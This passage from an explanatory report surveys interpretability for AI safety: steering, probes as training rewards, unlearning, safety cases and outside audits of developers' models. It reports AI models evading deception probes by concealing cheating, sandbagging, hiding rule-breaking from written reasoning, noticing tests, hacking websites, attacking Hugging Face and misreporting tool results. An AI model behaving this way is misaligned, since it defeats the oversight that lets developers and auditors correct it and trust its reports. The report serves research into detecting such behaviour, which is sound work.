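Other attempts have mostly recovered known biology or produced leads that still need testing. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which sparse autoencoders found features for the active sites of proteins and other structures biologists already knew about. These results show that the method can find real biology.

Even a feature that matches a known concept may not be a good tool. One feature in the DNA model Evo 2 appeared to detect prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA models, tested the feature on other genomes. The feature worked cleanly on some but responded to unrelated DNA in others. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier built on the same model.

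Models trained on gene activity in single cells have given even more mixed results. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) extracted a compact, reusable algorithm for blood-cell development from one of them. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) found 29,864 links between biological processes that had little support in reference databases and might be discoveries. But when the researchers compared the model's gene-level predictions with experiments that turned down individual genes, only 56.4% had the right direction, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

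*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) suggests a reason for this. It found that the attention layers of these models mostly reflect which genes are active together, not which genes control others. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, and then turning one down may not affect the other.

| Knowledge extracted | New? | Check independent of the model | Use without the model |
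|---|---|---|---|
| Chess concepts | Probably, according to the grandmasters | None; AlphaZero's moves were the standard | Yes, by players who have studied the examples |
| Fragment length in Alzheimer's | New for Alzheimer's; already studied in cancer | A small test on 25 other people | Yes, as a simple classifier |
| Prophage feature in Evo 2 | No | Tests on other genomes, with uneven results | No |
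| Links between biological processes | Thousands of candidates | Gene experiments gave weak support | Only as hypotheses to test |

A laboratory check has gone better in at least one case, which Cai and colleagues also describe. Researchers used a model called Geneformer to simulate deleting genes and find possible treatment targets for a disease of the heart muscle, and experiments then supported some of them. But the researchers used the model as a simulator and did not have to understand how it worked, which for safety purposes is closer to asking an AI for advice than to using it as a microscope.

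### A good predictor can have the wrong explanation

A model can also make accurate predictions without having learned anything worth extracting. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined a model that predicted planets' orbits very well. When the researchers had it predict the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a nonsensical law of gravity.

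*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it never learned an accurate map of space. The researchers replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The new model learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as in Newton's theory.

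This shows that better design can produce a model with more useful knowledge. But the researchers could recognise the right answer because Newton had already found it. Scientists working on an unsolved problem would have no known answer to compare against, and two models could predict equally well but work differently inside.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, conclude that interpretability explains the model and not the world. They argue that developers have to encourage models to learn real mechanisms during training, because nobody can later extract what a model never learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes treating whatever researchers find in a model as a hypothesis and testing it independently, as Goodfire began to do with fragment length.

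That is a sensible way to do science, but it is a problem for microscope AI. Hubinger thought the proposal would work best for a few important decisions, such as those a chief executive makes. Often nobody can test such decisions by experiment first, so people would have to rely on what they had read in the model, and a mistaken or deceptive reading could do a lot of damage.

### Competing with agents

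Hubinger considered competitiveness perhaps the biggest uncertainty about microscope AI. Microscope AI would be little use for work that needs fine physical control, or for large numbers of small decisions that would be too expensive to leave to people. He thought it could still compete on high-level decisions, especially if customers would pay more for a human decision-maker. Olah thought that a group of developers with a large lead might be able to rely on microscopes long enough to learn how to make agents safe.

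The wide use of agents in 2026 makes both hopes look less realistic. Even in biology, where extraction has had some success, researchers are connecting scientific models to agents. Cai and colleagues describe systems such as Biomni, which plan an analysis and call these models as tools. The only evidence so far of how many biologists use such systems comes from surveys. But an agent can use a model's prediction immediately, while extracting the knowledge behind it could take a research team months and might fail.

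An agent that uses a scientific model can misreport the model's results. One agent correctly named SORT1 as the gene through which a DNA variant affects cholesterol, and cited a model called AlphaGenome as evidence, but AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. The agent also got the direction of the effect wrong. A scientist who knew what the model had learned would be more likely to notice such mistakes. This is a good reason to study the models that agents use, but it supports supervising agents rather than doing without them.

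The chess study gives some idea of how much people might lose by relying on extracted knowledge. After their lesson, four of the world's best players still missed AlphaZero's move in more than half the puzzles. Anyone who wanted only the best move would use the program. Grandmasters have a reason to learn its ideas because tournaments ban computer help. No such rule stops companies from running agents, and creating one would require the kind of cooperation between rivals that microscope AI was supposed to make less necessary.

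The experiments therefore support the scientific value of extracting knowledge much more than they support the safety argument. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, excluded knowledge extraction from its 2026 call for interpretability research. The safety argument would look stronger if people using extracted knowledge matched an agent at commercially important work, and if that knowledge came from a model capable enough to pose a real risk when run as an agent.

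## Can understanding a model's internals help correct it?

Olah hoped that interpretability would let developers improve a model deliberately instead of by trial and error. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers could adjust the training as it ran if they could see what each example was teaching the model. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's testers had noticed before its release that something felt "off". With better debugging tools, they might have traced that impression to a specific change in the model and found its cause.

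The argument assumes that researchers can isolate the cause of a fault and change it without disturbing much else. Researchers have tried to do this by editing a model's activations while it runs, limiting what fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can teach it, and rewarding it according to readings of its activations.

### Steering a model while it runs

The Dallas experiment used steering to test an explanation, but developers can also use it to change a trait they dislike. They add a direction to the activations at one layer:

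h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the original activations at a token, *v* is the direction for the trait, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. A negative *α* reduces the trait.

To find *v*, researchers usually run the model on texts that show the trait and texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose that in a toy network of three neurons, flattering answers average (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and frank ones average (0.3, 0.2, 0.6). Then *v* is (0.6, 0, −0.2). If *α* is −0.5, adding *αv* changes activations of (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.6), which the later layers then use. The edit doesn't change the model's parameters, so the developer can switch it off at any time. The weights of a probe can also serve as *v*, though a direction that detects a trait may not control it.

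*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the edit the same and changed only the activations used to calculate *v*, which substantially changed how often steering worked. The best directions came from points where the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour, rather than from text that merely contained it.

The obvious alternative to steering a model is to prompt it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the two on personality, sentiment and language features, and prompting did better overall. It scored around 3.0 on the benchmark's combined measure, while the strongest steering method scored about 2.4 on both personality and sentiment and less than 2.3 on language features. Steering matched or beat prompting only when the target was very broad, and it got worse as the target became more specific. This is a serious problem for using steering to correct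 models, since developers usually want to fix a particular fault.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found a likely reason for the gap. They measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. So they let the strength depend on the activations:

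h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v

The function *λ* is a small probe whose output is never negative. It was trained, together with *v*, to reproduce the effect of successful prompts. The resulting method beat existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks. This is a good example of a better understanding of a model leading to a better tool, but a developer who already has a working prompt may gain little from imitating that prompt. The strongest reason to do so is security, because an attacker can sometimes override a prompt with their own instructions.

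Steering can also damage other abilities. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to help models judge whether an argument is valid without being swayed by how believable its conclusion is. On a measure of accuracy that penalises this bias, a steered Qwen model scored 95.0% in English, while a fine-tuned one scored 98.6%. Moderate steering largely preserved the models' fluency, but strong steering reduced it significantly. Scores on factual questions fell sharply, probably because steering suppressed information about the text's meaning that the models need to answer them.

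### Limiting what fine-tuning can teach

Training examples often teach a model unintended lessons as well as intended ones. Goodfire gives the example of maths solutions written in pirate speech, which would make a model better at maths but also teach it to talk like a pirate. Researchers can see both lessons by breaking the training update into features.

The simplest way to block the unwanted lesson is to remove the part of each update that points along its direction. If *g* is the update and *v* has length 1, the model receives

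g′ = g − (v · g)v

Goodfire reports that this eventually fails. The examples still reward pirate speech, so the model finds another way to represent it.

In preventative steering, the developer avoids this conflict by adding the direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then removing it afterwards. If *v* pushes the model towards flattery, for example, the model can fit flattering examples with smaller changes to its parameters. Less of the flattery should then remain once the developer removes *v*.

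Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three open models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (stating made-up information as fact). With ordinary fine-tuning, the models showed the encouraged trait at rates of 89–100%. The table gives the results at the strongest setting of preventative steering. Its last two columns show how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

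| Model | Trait in the data | Trait after preventative steering | Harmful compliance, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful compliance, preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
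| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The method only partly prevented the traits it targeted. It did little harm to the models' general capability, since scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the researchers changed the steering strength. Steering against hallucination also had a large unintended effect, restoring much of the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened.

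Other side effects were unwelcome. Steering the larger Qwen model against sycophancy left its HarmBench score unchanged but raised its compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark from 42% to 59%. A developer who checked only sycophancy, MMLU and HarmBench would have missed the increase. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Rewarding a model for what its activations show

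Checking long factual answers takes a lot of work because someone has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues, all at Goodfire, used probes for most of this checking to try to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Their method has four steps.

1. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks a sample of Gemma's claims using web search. Probes learn to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations.
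2. As Gemma writes, one probe picks out factual claims and another estimates whether each is false.
3. When a claim looks false, the system asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations unless it also changes what it writes.

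The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting individual claims. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting the corrections into the answer while Gemma was generating it, which apparently led to fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The full result also required generating 32 candidate corrections for each suspicious claim and choosing among them. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no extra training, the original Gemma hallucinated roughly 31% less, so about half the benefit was available without using the probes as a reward.

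Even so, the probes found information that prompting didn't bring out. They were a much better guide to which correction to use than the grades Gemma gave its own corrections in words. With 256 candidates to choose from, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on those grades. The trained model's MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. It made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Running the probes for most of the training cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check everything would have cost an estimated $344,000.

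Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it made could have inflated the result. The researchers checked many of its judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

### Does training against a detector ruin it?

Many safety researchers object to this kind of training, which some of them call "the most forbidden technique". A model that loses reward whenever a detector responds may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving in a way the detector no longer picks up, and the developer sees the same improvement in both cases.

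Suppose a detector finds a bad habit in 100 models, and training against the detector removes the habit from 90 of them but only hides it in the other ten. All 100 now pass. Most of the models have improved, but auditors can't use that detector to find the ten that still have the habit. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* makes the more general objection that pressure to satisfy an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool. For this reason, some researchers would use the tools only on the finished model, as Nanda preferred in 2022.

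*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, provides evidence for both sides. They trained models on tasks that tempted them to cheat, and penalised them when a probe detected deception. Some models became honest and others learned to conceal the cheating. A large enough penalty could produce honest models when combined with a strong constraint that kept the model close to its original behaviour. They also found that a model's internal representations can drift during reinforcement learning until a probe stops working, even if the probe is not used in training.

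*Steering RL Training* tested several ways to stop models from cheating on programming problems. Penalties from imperfect monitors, including a probe, reduced cheating, though less accurate monitors tended to make the models worse at programming. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of such experiments, the probe penalty eliminated cheating in every run even though the probe was only about 80% accurate. But in a minority of runs, the model showed signs of learning to evade a monitor.

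Goodfire's own evidence comes from the hallucination study. After training, the scoring probes worked about as well on the new model's activations as on the original's. Goodfire attributes this to "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the method that works out which parameters to adjust in training), which means giving the model an easier way to earn reward than evading the probe. Answering "I don't know" instead of inventing a fact is easy for a model. The result is encouraging for problems with a similarly easy honest answer, but it may not carry over to tasks where cheating earns a high reward and the honest solution is hard to find.

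*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on this technique but doesn't endorse using it in the most advanced models. It argues that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that internals might offer better measures of certain things, such as whether a model acted well only because someone was watching. The author worries more about repeatedly retraining a probe during training than about using a fixed one, because retraining could teach a model to represent things in ways no probe can read. With a fixed probe, researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. A commenter doubted that companies would wait for such checks, and argued that if a technique appears to solve a commercial problem such as cheating, they may assume it hasn't taught the model to conceal anything until someone proves otherwise.

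Both Goodfire and the review propose reserving some interpretability tools for audits. A developer could use probes that take little compute during training, then audit the finished model with slower, more powerful tools that were not used in training. This works only if the reserved tools have different weaknesses from the ones used in training. Many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training against one could also weaken the others. Goodfire acknowledges that its solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. Until then, if a detector used in training finds no problem, that result should count for very little in an audit.

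### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers who try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge can mistake refusal for success. One method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cut a model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the model had mostly learned to refuse. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that most of the unlearned models they examined still favoured the correct answers.

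To judge whether a model has really lost knowledge, researchers need to compare it with one that never had it. For *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) invented 156 people, taught some models where the people were born, and trained others without the facts to be forgotten. Kaleem also built models that could no longer state the facts but certainly still contained them, because their lower layers had not changed. Ordinary questions could not distinguish these models from ones that had never learned the facts, but probes could.

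The probes were less reliable on real unlearning methods. After two of these methods, the probe results suggested that the facts were gone. But when Kaleem retaught the models half of the forgotten facts, the models recovered the other half far better than a model that had never learned them would. A clean probe result therefore didn't prove that the facts had been removed. Kaleem used two very small models, so the details may not hold for larger ones.

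A simpler test, which needed only output probabilities, identified every unlearned model. A model that was never taught about a person should not rate the correct birthplace as especially unlikely, but the unlearned models gave it a far lower probability than the untaught models did. This test is difficult to use on a commercial model because the developer would need a comparable model trained without the dangerous knowledge, and a developer who had one could release it instead.

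## Can interpretability provide evidence for a safety case?

A clean probe result did not prove that Kaleem's models had lost the forgotten facts. The same problem arises on a larger scale in a safety case, which has to justify a claim that something dangerous is absent.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Companies that run nuclear plants or build aircraft were writing safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. A safety case begins with a claim about one system in one use, for example that running a certain model as a coding agent inside the company for six months will not cause a catastrophe. It then breaks this claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and supports each with evidence such as test results. A reviewer can then see which claim is weak and what else depends on it, which is hard to do with a list of reassuring results.

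For the coding agent, the developer might argue that the model has no goal that would lead it to sabotage the company's work, that it could not do serious damage if it tried, or that monitoring would stop it in time. Conclusive evidence for any one of these would be enough, but developers rarely have it, so they combine several arguments.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments that an advanced AI model is safe into four kinds: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model could cause one but is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) adapted these arguments to the risk that a model secretly pursues its own goals, and concluded that developers could not yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions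 the arguments need.

Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), which Anthropic published, outlines three hypothetical arguments. One relies mainly on interpretability, another on control measures, and the third on an analysis of what training rewards. Amodei expects formal tests of models' internals to become part of how Anthropic approves its most capable models.

### Where interpretability could enter

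The most ambitious use of interpretability in a safety case is to show that a model has no harmful goal after it has passed every behavioural test. But nobody knows in general what a goal looks like inside a large model. Auditors therefore look for signs that might accompany a harmful goal, such as activations related to deception, and a model could have the goal without any of these signs.

Arguments from inability require less. If a model fails every test of whether it can sabotage a large software project, the developer mainly has to show that the tests measured its full ability. A probe for sandbagging could help with that, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that probes were unreliable. It also found that training on a single correct demonstration of a task worked better, restoring the sandbagging models' full performance without any interpretability. A developer who can do the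 same has less need for a probe.

Interpretability could also show whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. If a model cannot plan serious sabotage without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads its reasoning would have a good chance of catching the plan, and the developer would not have to determine the model's goals. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring how much the model can work out without writing out its reasoning, and by comparing its activations with what it writes.

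They have already found discrepancies, as when Claude Opus 4.6 chose an even number because of a reward it never mentioned. A small omission like that does not refute the argument, which concerns plans too long to carry out without written reasoning. But the argument gets weaker with each new model that can solve harder problems without it.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. An audit finds such goals 80% of the time, and it wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of models that have none. Out of 1,000 models like this, 100 have the goal. The audit catches 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 900 harmless models, it flags 45 and clears 855. The audit has therefore cleared 875 models, 20 of which are dangerous:

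20 / 875 ≈ 2.3%

A clean result has lowered the probability from 10% to about 2.3%. That reduction is useful, but 2.3% may still be far too high for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

Lowering the probability to 0.1% would take a detection rate of about 99.1%, and the developer would also have to show that the audit achieves that rate. If the true detection rate is *d*, the chance of finding the goal in all *n* independent test cases is *dⁿ*. For a rate of 99.1%, this chance falls below 5% at about 350 cases, so 350 successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least that high. With one miss, the developer would need about 550 cases.

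In practice the audit would have to detect more than 99.1% of goals, because at exactly that rate it would have only a 5% chance of getting through the 350 cases without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it would need to detect about 99.97%. Published results, including those from the auditing game, are far below this rate.

Combining methods looks easier, but a goal that escapes one audit is likely to be hard for the others to catch too. If three audits each had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, three clean results would lower the probability to about 0.1%. At least one audit would raise a false alarm for about 14% of harmless models, which a developer could probably tolerate. If a second audit instead caught only 30% of the goals that the first had missed, two clean results would leave a probability of about 1.7%.

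The prior probability matters just as much. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the original audit would lower the probability to about 0.2%. The prior has to come from evidence other than audits, such as experience with similar models, and reasonable people can disagree about it by a factor of ten or more.

### Why planted test cases may not justify the figure

Researchers don't have 350 models that developed dangerous goals by accident, so they would have to train such models deliberately. The auditing game had one target model, and Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms for their study of lie detectors. Researchers could make 350, but these might not count as 350 independent tests. For example, the models might come from only ten training methods, and the audit might tend to succeed or fail on all the models from a given method. Success on all ten methods would then show, with 95% confidence,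 only that the detection rate is above about 74%.

Even a large and varied set could mislead, because planted goals may be easier to find than accidental ones. If an audit caught 99.5% of planted goals but only 60% of accidental ones, the developer would calculate a remaining risk of about 0.06% when the real figure was about 4.5%. Running more tests on planted goals would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure without revealing the error.

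Researchers could reduce the problem by having people who know nothing about the audit build the test cases, and by including failures that nobody planted. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it has tested its alignment arguments on model organisms, though less extensively than it had intended.

### What Anthropic's risk reports relied on

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest that any developer has come to publishing a full safety case about a model's goals. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's models at the time posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed that the risk was low.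 It based this judgment on experience with earlier models and the limits of what Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could do. METR also thought the models might be reasoning in misaligned ways that nobody had detected.

Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 based its argument on three main claims: experience with earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, an assessment of the model had found none, and the model could not undermine that assessment. The report listed "exploratory interpretability" under the third claim, alongside tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage, hide messages in its text and reason without revealing it.

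METR's review (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the assessment was, given that the model might know when it was being tested. Interpretability could contribute most to this part of the safety case. The readings of Opus 4.6 had supported the case but also weakened it, because they revealed awareness of testing that the model had not mentioned.

Something similar happened with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of the model, describes a new 24-hour testing period that the model had to pass before staff could use it as an agent. A team that included interpretability researchers ran about a dozen kinds of test and found no sign of a coherent misaligned goal, but the tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later. When the model broke rules, its internals regularly contained representations of rule-breaking or concealment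 that did not appear in its written reasoning. So interpretability helped explain bad behaviour after it occurred, but the earlier clean result had been a poor guide to how the model would behave.

### The August 2026 argument

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* made the argument much more explicit by defining misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. Anthropic says someone might gain that understanding through, for example, interpretability tools "that may not currently exist." The definition therefore includes scheming that never shows in the output, and Anthropic has to argue about something it mostly cannot observe.

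The report divides the risk into three parts. One comes from misalignment Anthropic knows about. The others come from unknown misalignment, which may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or may appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each part is

probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nothing prevents

An audit mainly affects the probability. The audit in the worked example would cut it from 10% to 2.3%, a little less than a quarter of its original value. Evidence that the model would fail in 99 out of 100 attempts to cause serious harm could reduce the expected harm to a hundredth. With current tools, a developer would understandably get more reassurance from a model's incompetence than from its internals.

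Anthropic gives four reasons to think that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment, but only "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of how it trained these models. Together, the four reasons can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them if they would fail in different ways. But if a model was hiding its goals well, at least the first two could fail together, because the earlier models that seemed safe had passed similar assessments.

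Interpretability contributes mainly to the alignment assessment. Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap update calls it an important part of that assessment and notes that all recent system cards, the documents published with new models, include evidence from it. It is therefore part of one of the four reasons for one of the report's eight main claims. Neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer has published a risk report in which interpretability is the main support. So far, it has supplied some of the evidence, and other arguments would remain without it.

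Much of the case depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one were false. It found the models bad at reasoning without writing down their steps, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz points out that this evidence comes from evaluations, in which a model with strong covert capabilities could hide them. He thinks readings from natural language autoencoders provide some reassurance about this.

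He is less persuaded by Anthropic's view that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment. He argues that if a model is dangerously misaligned, its awareness of being tested would undermine the assessment much more than an ordinary model's would. This is a strong objection because a safety case depends on the detection rate for dangerous models, which have the most reason to behave well when they notice a test.

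Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed having put a good deal of grading pressure on its models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" rather than the "very low" that its claims implied, because of the added uncertainty.

### METR's October 2026 review

METR again agreed with the conclusion but gave much less weight to most of the reasons for it. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes gave low risk as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have been enough.

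They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Mowshowitz cites public evidence for the same worry. During Anthropic's evaluations, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three cases in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

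The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it did neither. The reviewers could judge whether the argument worked if the evidence was as described, but they could not examine a model to check that evidence.

Their conclusion suggests that today's interpretability can't be the main support for a safety case. If the case relies on models being unable to do enough damage, it gets weaker as they become more capable, even if they are no less aligned. Control measures could replace some of the lost support. Otherwise, evidence about what models are trying to do would soon have to become far more reliable.

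### What outside assessors may see

Outsiders are more likely to believe evidence from a model's internals if someone other than the developer has checked it. A model's internals are usually among the developer's most closely guarded secrets, so checking the evidence requires the developer's permission.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. In its roadmap, it also promises to propose by December 15 how governments could support such access and protect assessors' independence. In November, METR used extensive non-public data to review a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could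 remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the removed information. A safety case based on model internals would need at least this much openness, because readers could otherwise think no failure had been found when one had been redacted.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the terms.

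| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
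| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | About six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI says the assessments complement its own safety cases, and Apollo's task comes closest to reviewing one. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Interpretability could help most with the last claim. Apollo will have access to model versions from different stages of training, which might let it study activations, but most of the claims it will assess concern training and behaviour.

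Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced job is to study models' internals. It will help OpenAI's researchers debug models, which Mowshowitz says seems a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found the description of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest, because neither company had explained what "deep access" meant. Debugging could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it would provide much better evidence for a safety case if Goodfire also published how often its tools missed known problems, and OpenAI had no say in whether it did.

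Critics objected to the limits on all four assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence but cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mikita Balesni, who led the 2024 work on scheming and later worked at OpenAI, had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships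 over time.

More access would also give assessors more material than they could read. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said the agents' work often missed key details, was wrong or was overconfident. Assessors who studied activations would have even more data, and they would need to measure how often their AI assistants missed problems before they could quantify how much confidence to place in a finding of no problems.

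## Is reliable inspection of AI models by 2027 within reach?

A tool that reliably found problems inside a model would leave outside assessors with less to read. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's goal of having such a tool by 2027.

### Two dates in one essay

Amodei said Anthropic's goal was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he did not say how likely the company was to reach it.

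The other was his own bet on a more mature tool, an "MRI for AI" that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of fault even in very advanced systems. These include tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get past a model's safeguards. Developers would treat a fault and then scan again, as doctors do. Amodei would "bet strongly" on having such a tool within 5–10 years at the current rate of progress, which means between 2030 and 2035, so he could still win this bet if Anthropic misses its 2027 goal.

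He had recent reasons for optimism. Anthropic had begun to trace circuits, and several teams had found a fault that colleagues had planted in a model. Some of those teams had used interpretability tools to help. Anthropic had also identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% at most. He conceded that a complete list of concepts and circuits would not by itself show anyone how to reduce the risks.

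### The race with capabilities

Amodei thought AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the MRI arrives between 2030 and 2035, companies would run such systems for three to nine years without being able to inspect them properly. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how these systems work, given their importance to the economy and national security. He thought each advance in interpretability would improve the odds, so the race was not all or nothing. A tool available in 2027 that found most problems would arrive near the start of those years, when people would need it.

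The two ways to narrow the gap are to speed up interpretability and to delay the most powerful AI. To speed up interpretability, Amodei urged academics, independent researchers and rival companies to put more effort into the field. He warned competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers value an explanation for each decision. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed compulsory inspections for the time being because nobody yet knew what a law should require.

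To gain time, he recommended export controls on advanced chips to China. He argued that the controls could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that these countries could use part of it to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems.

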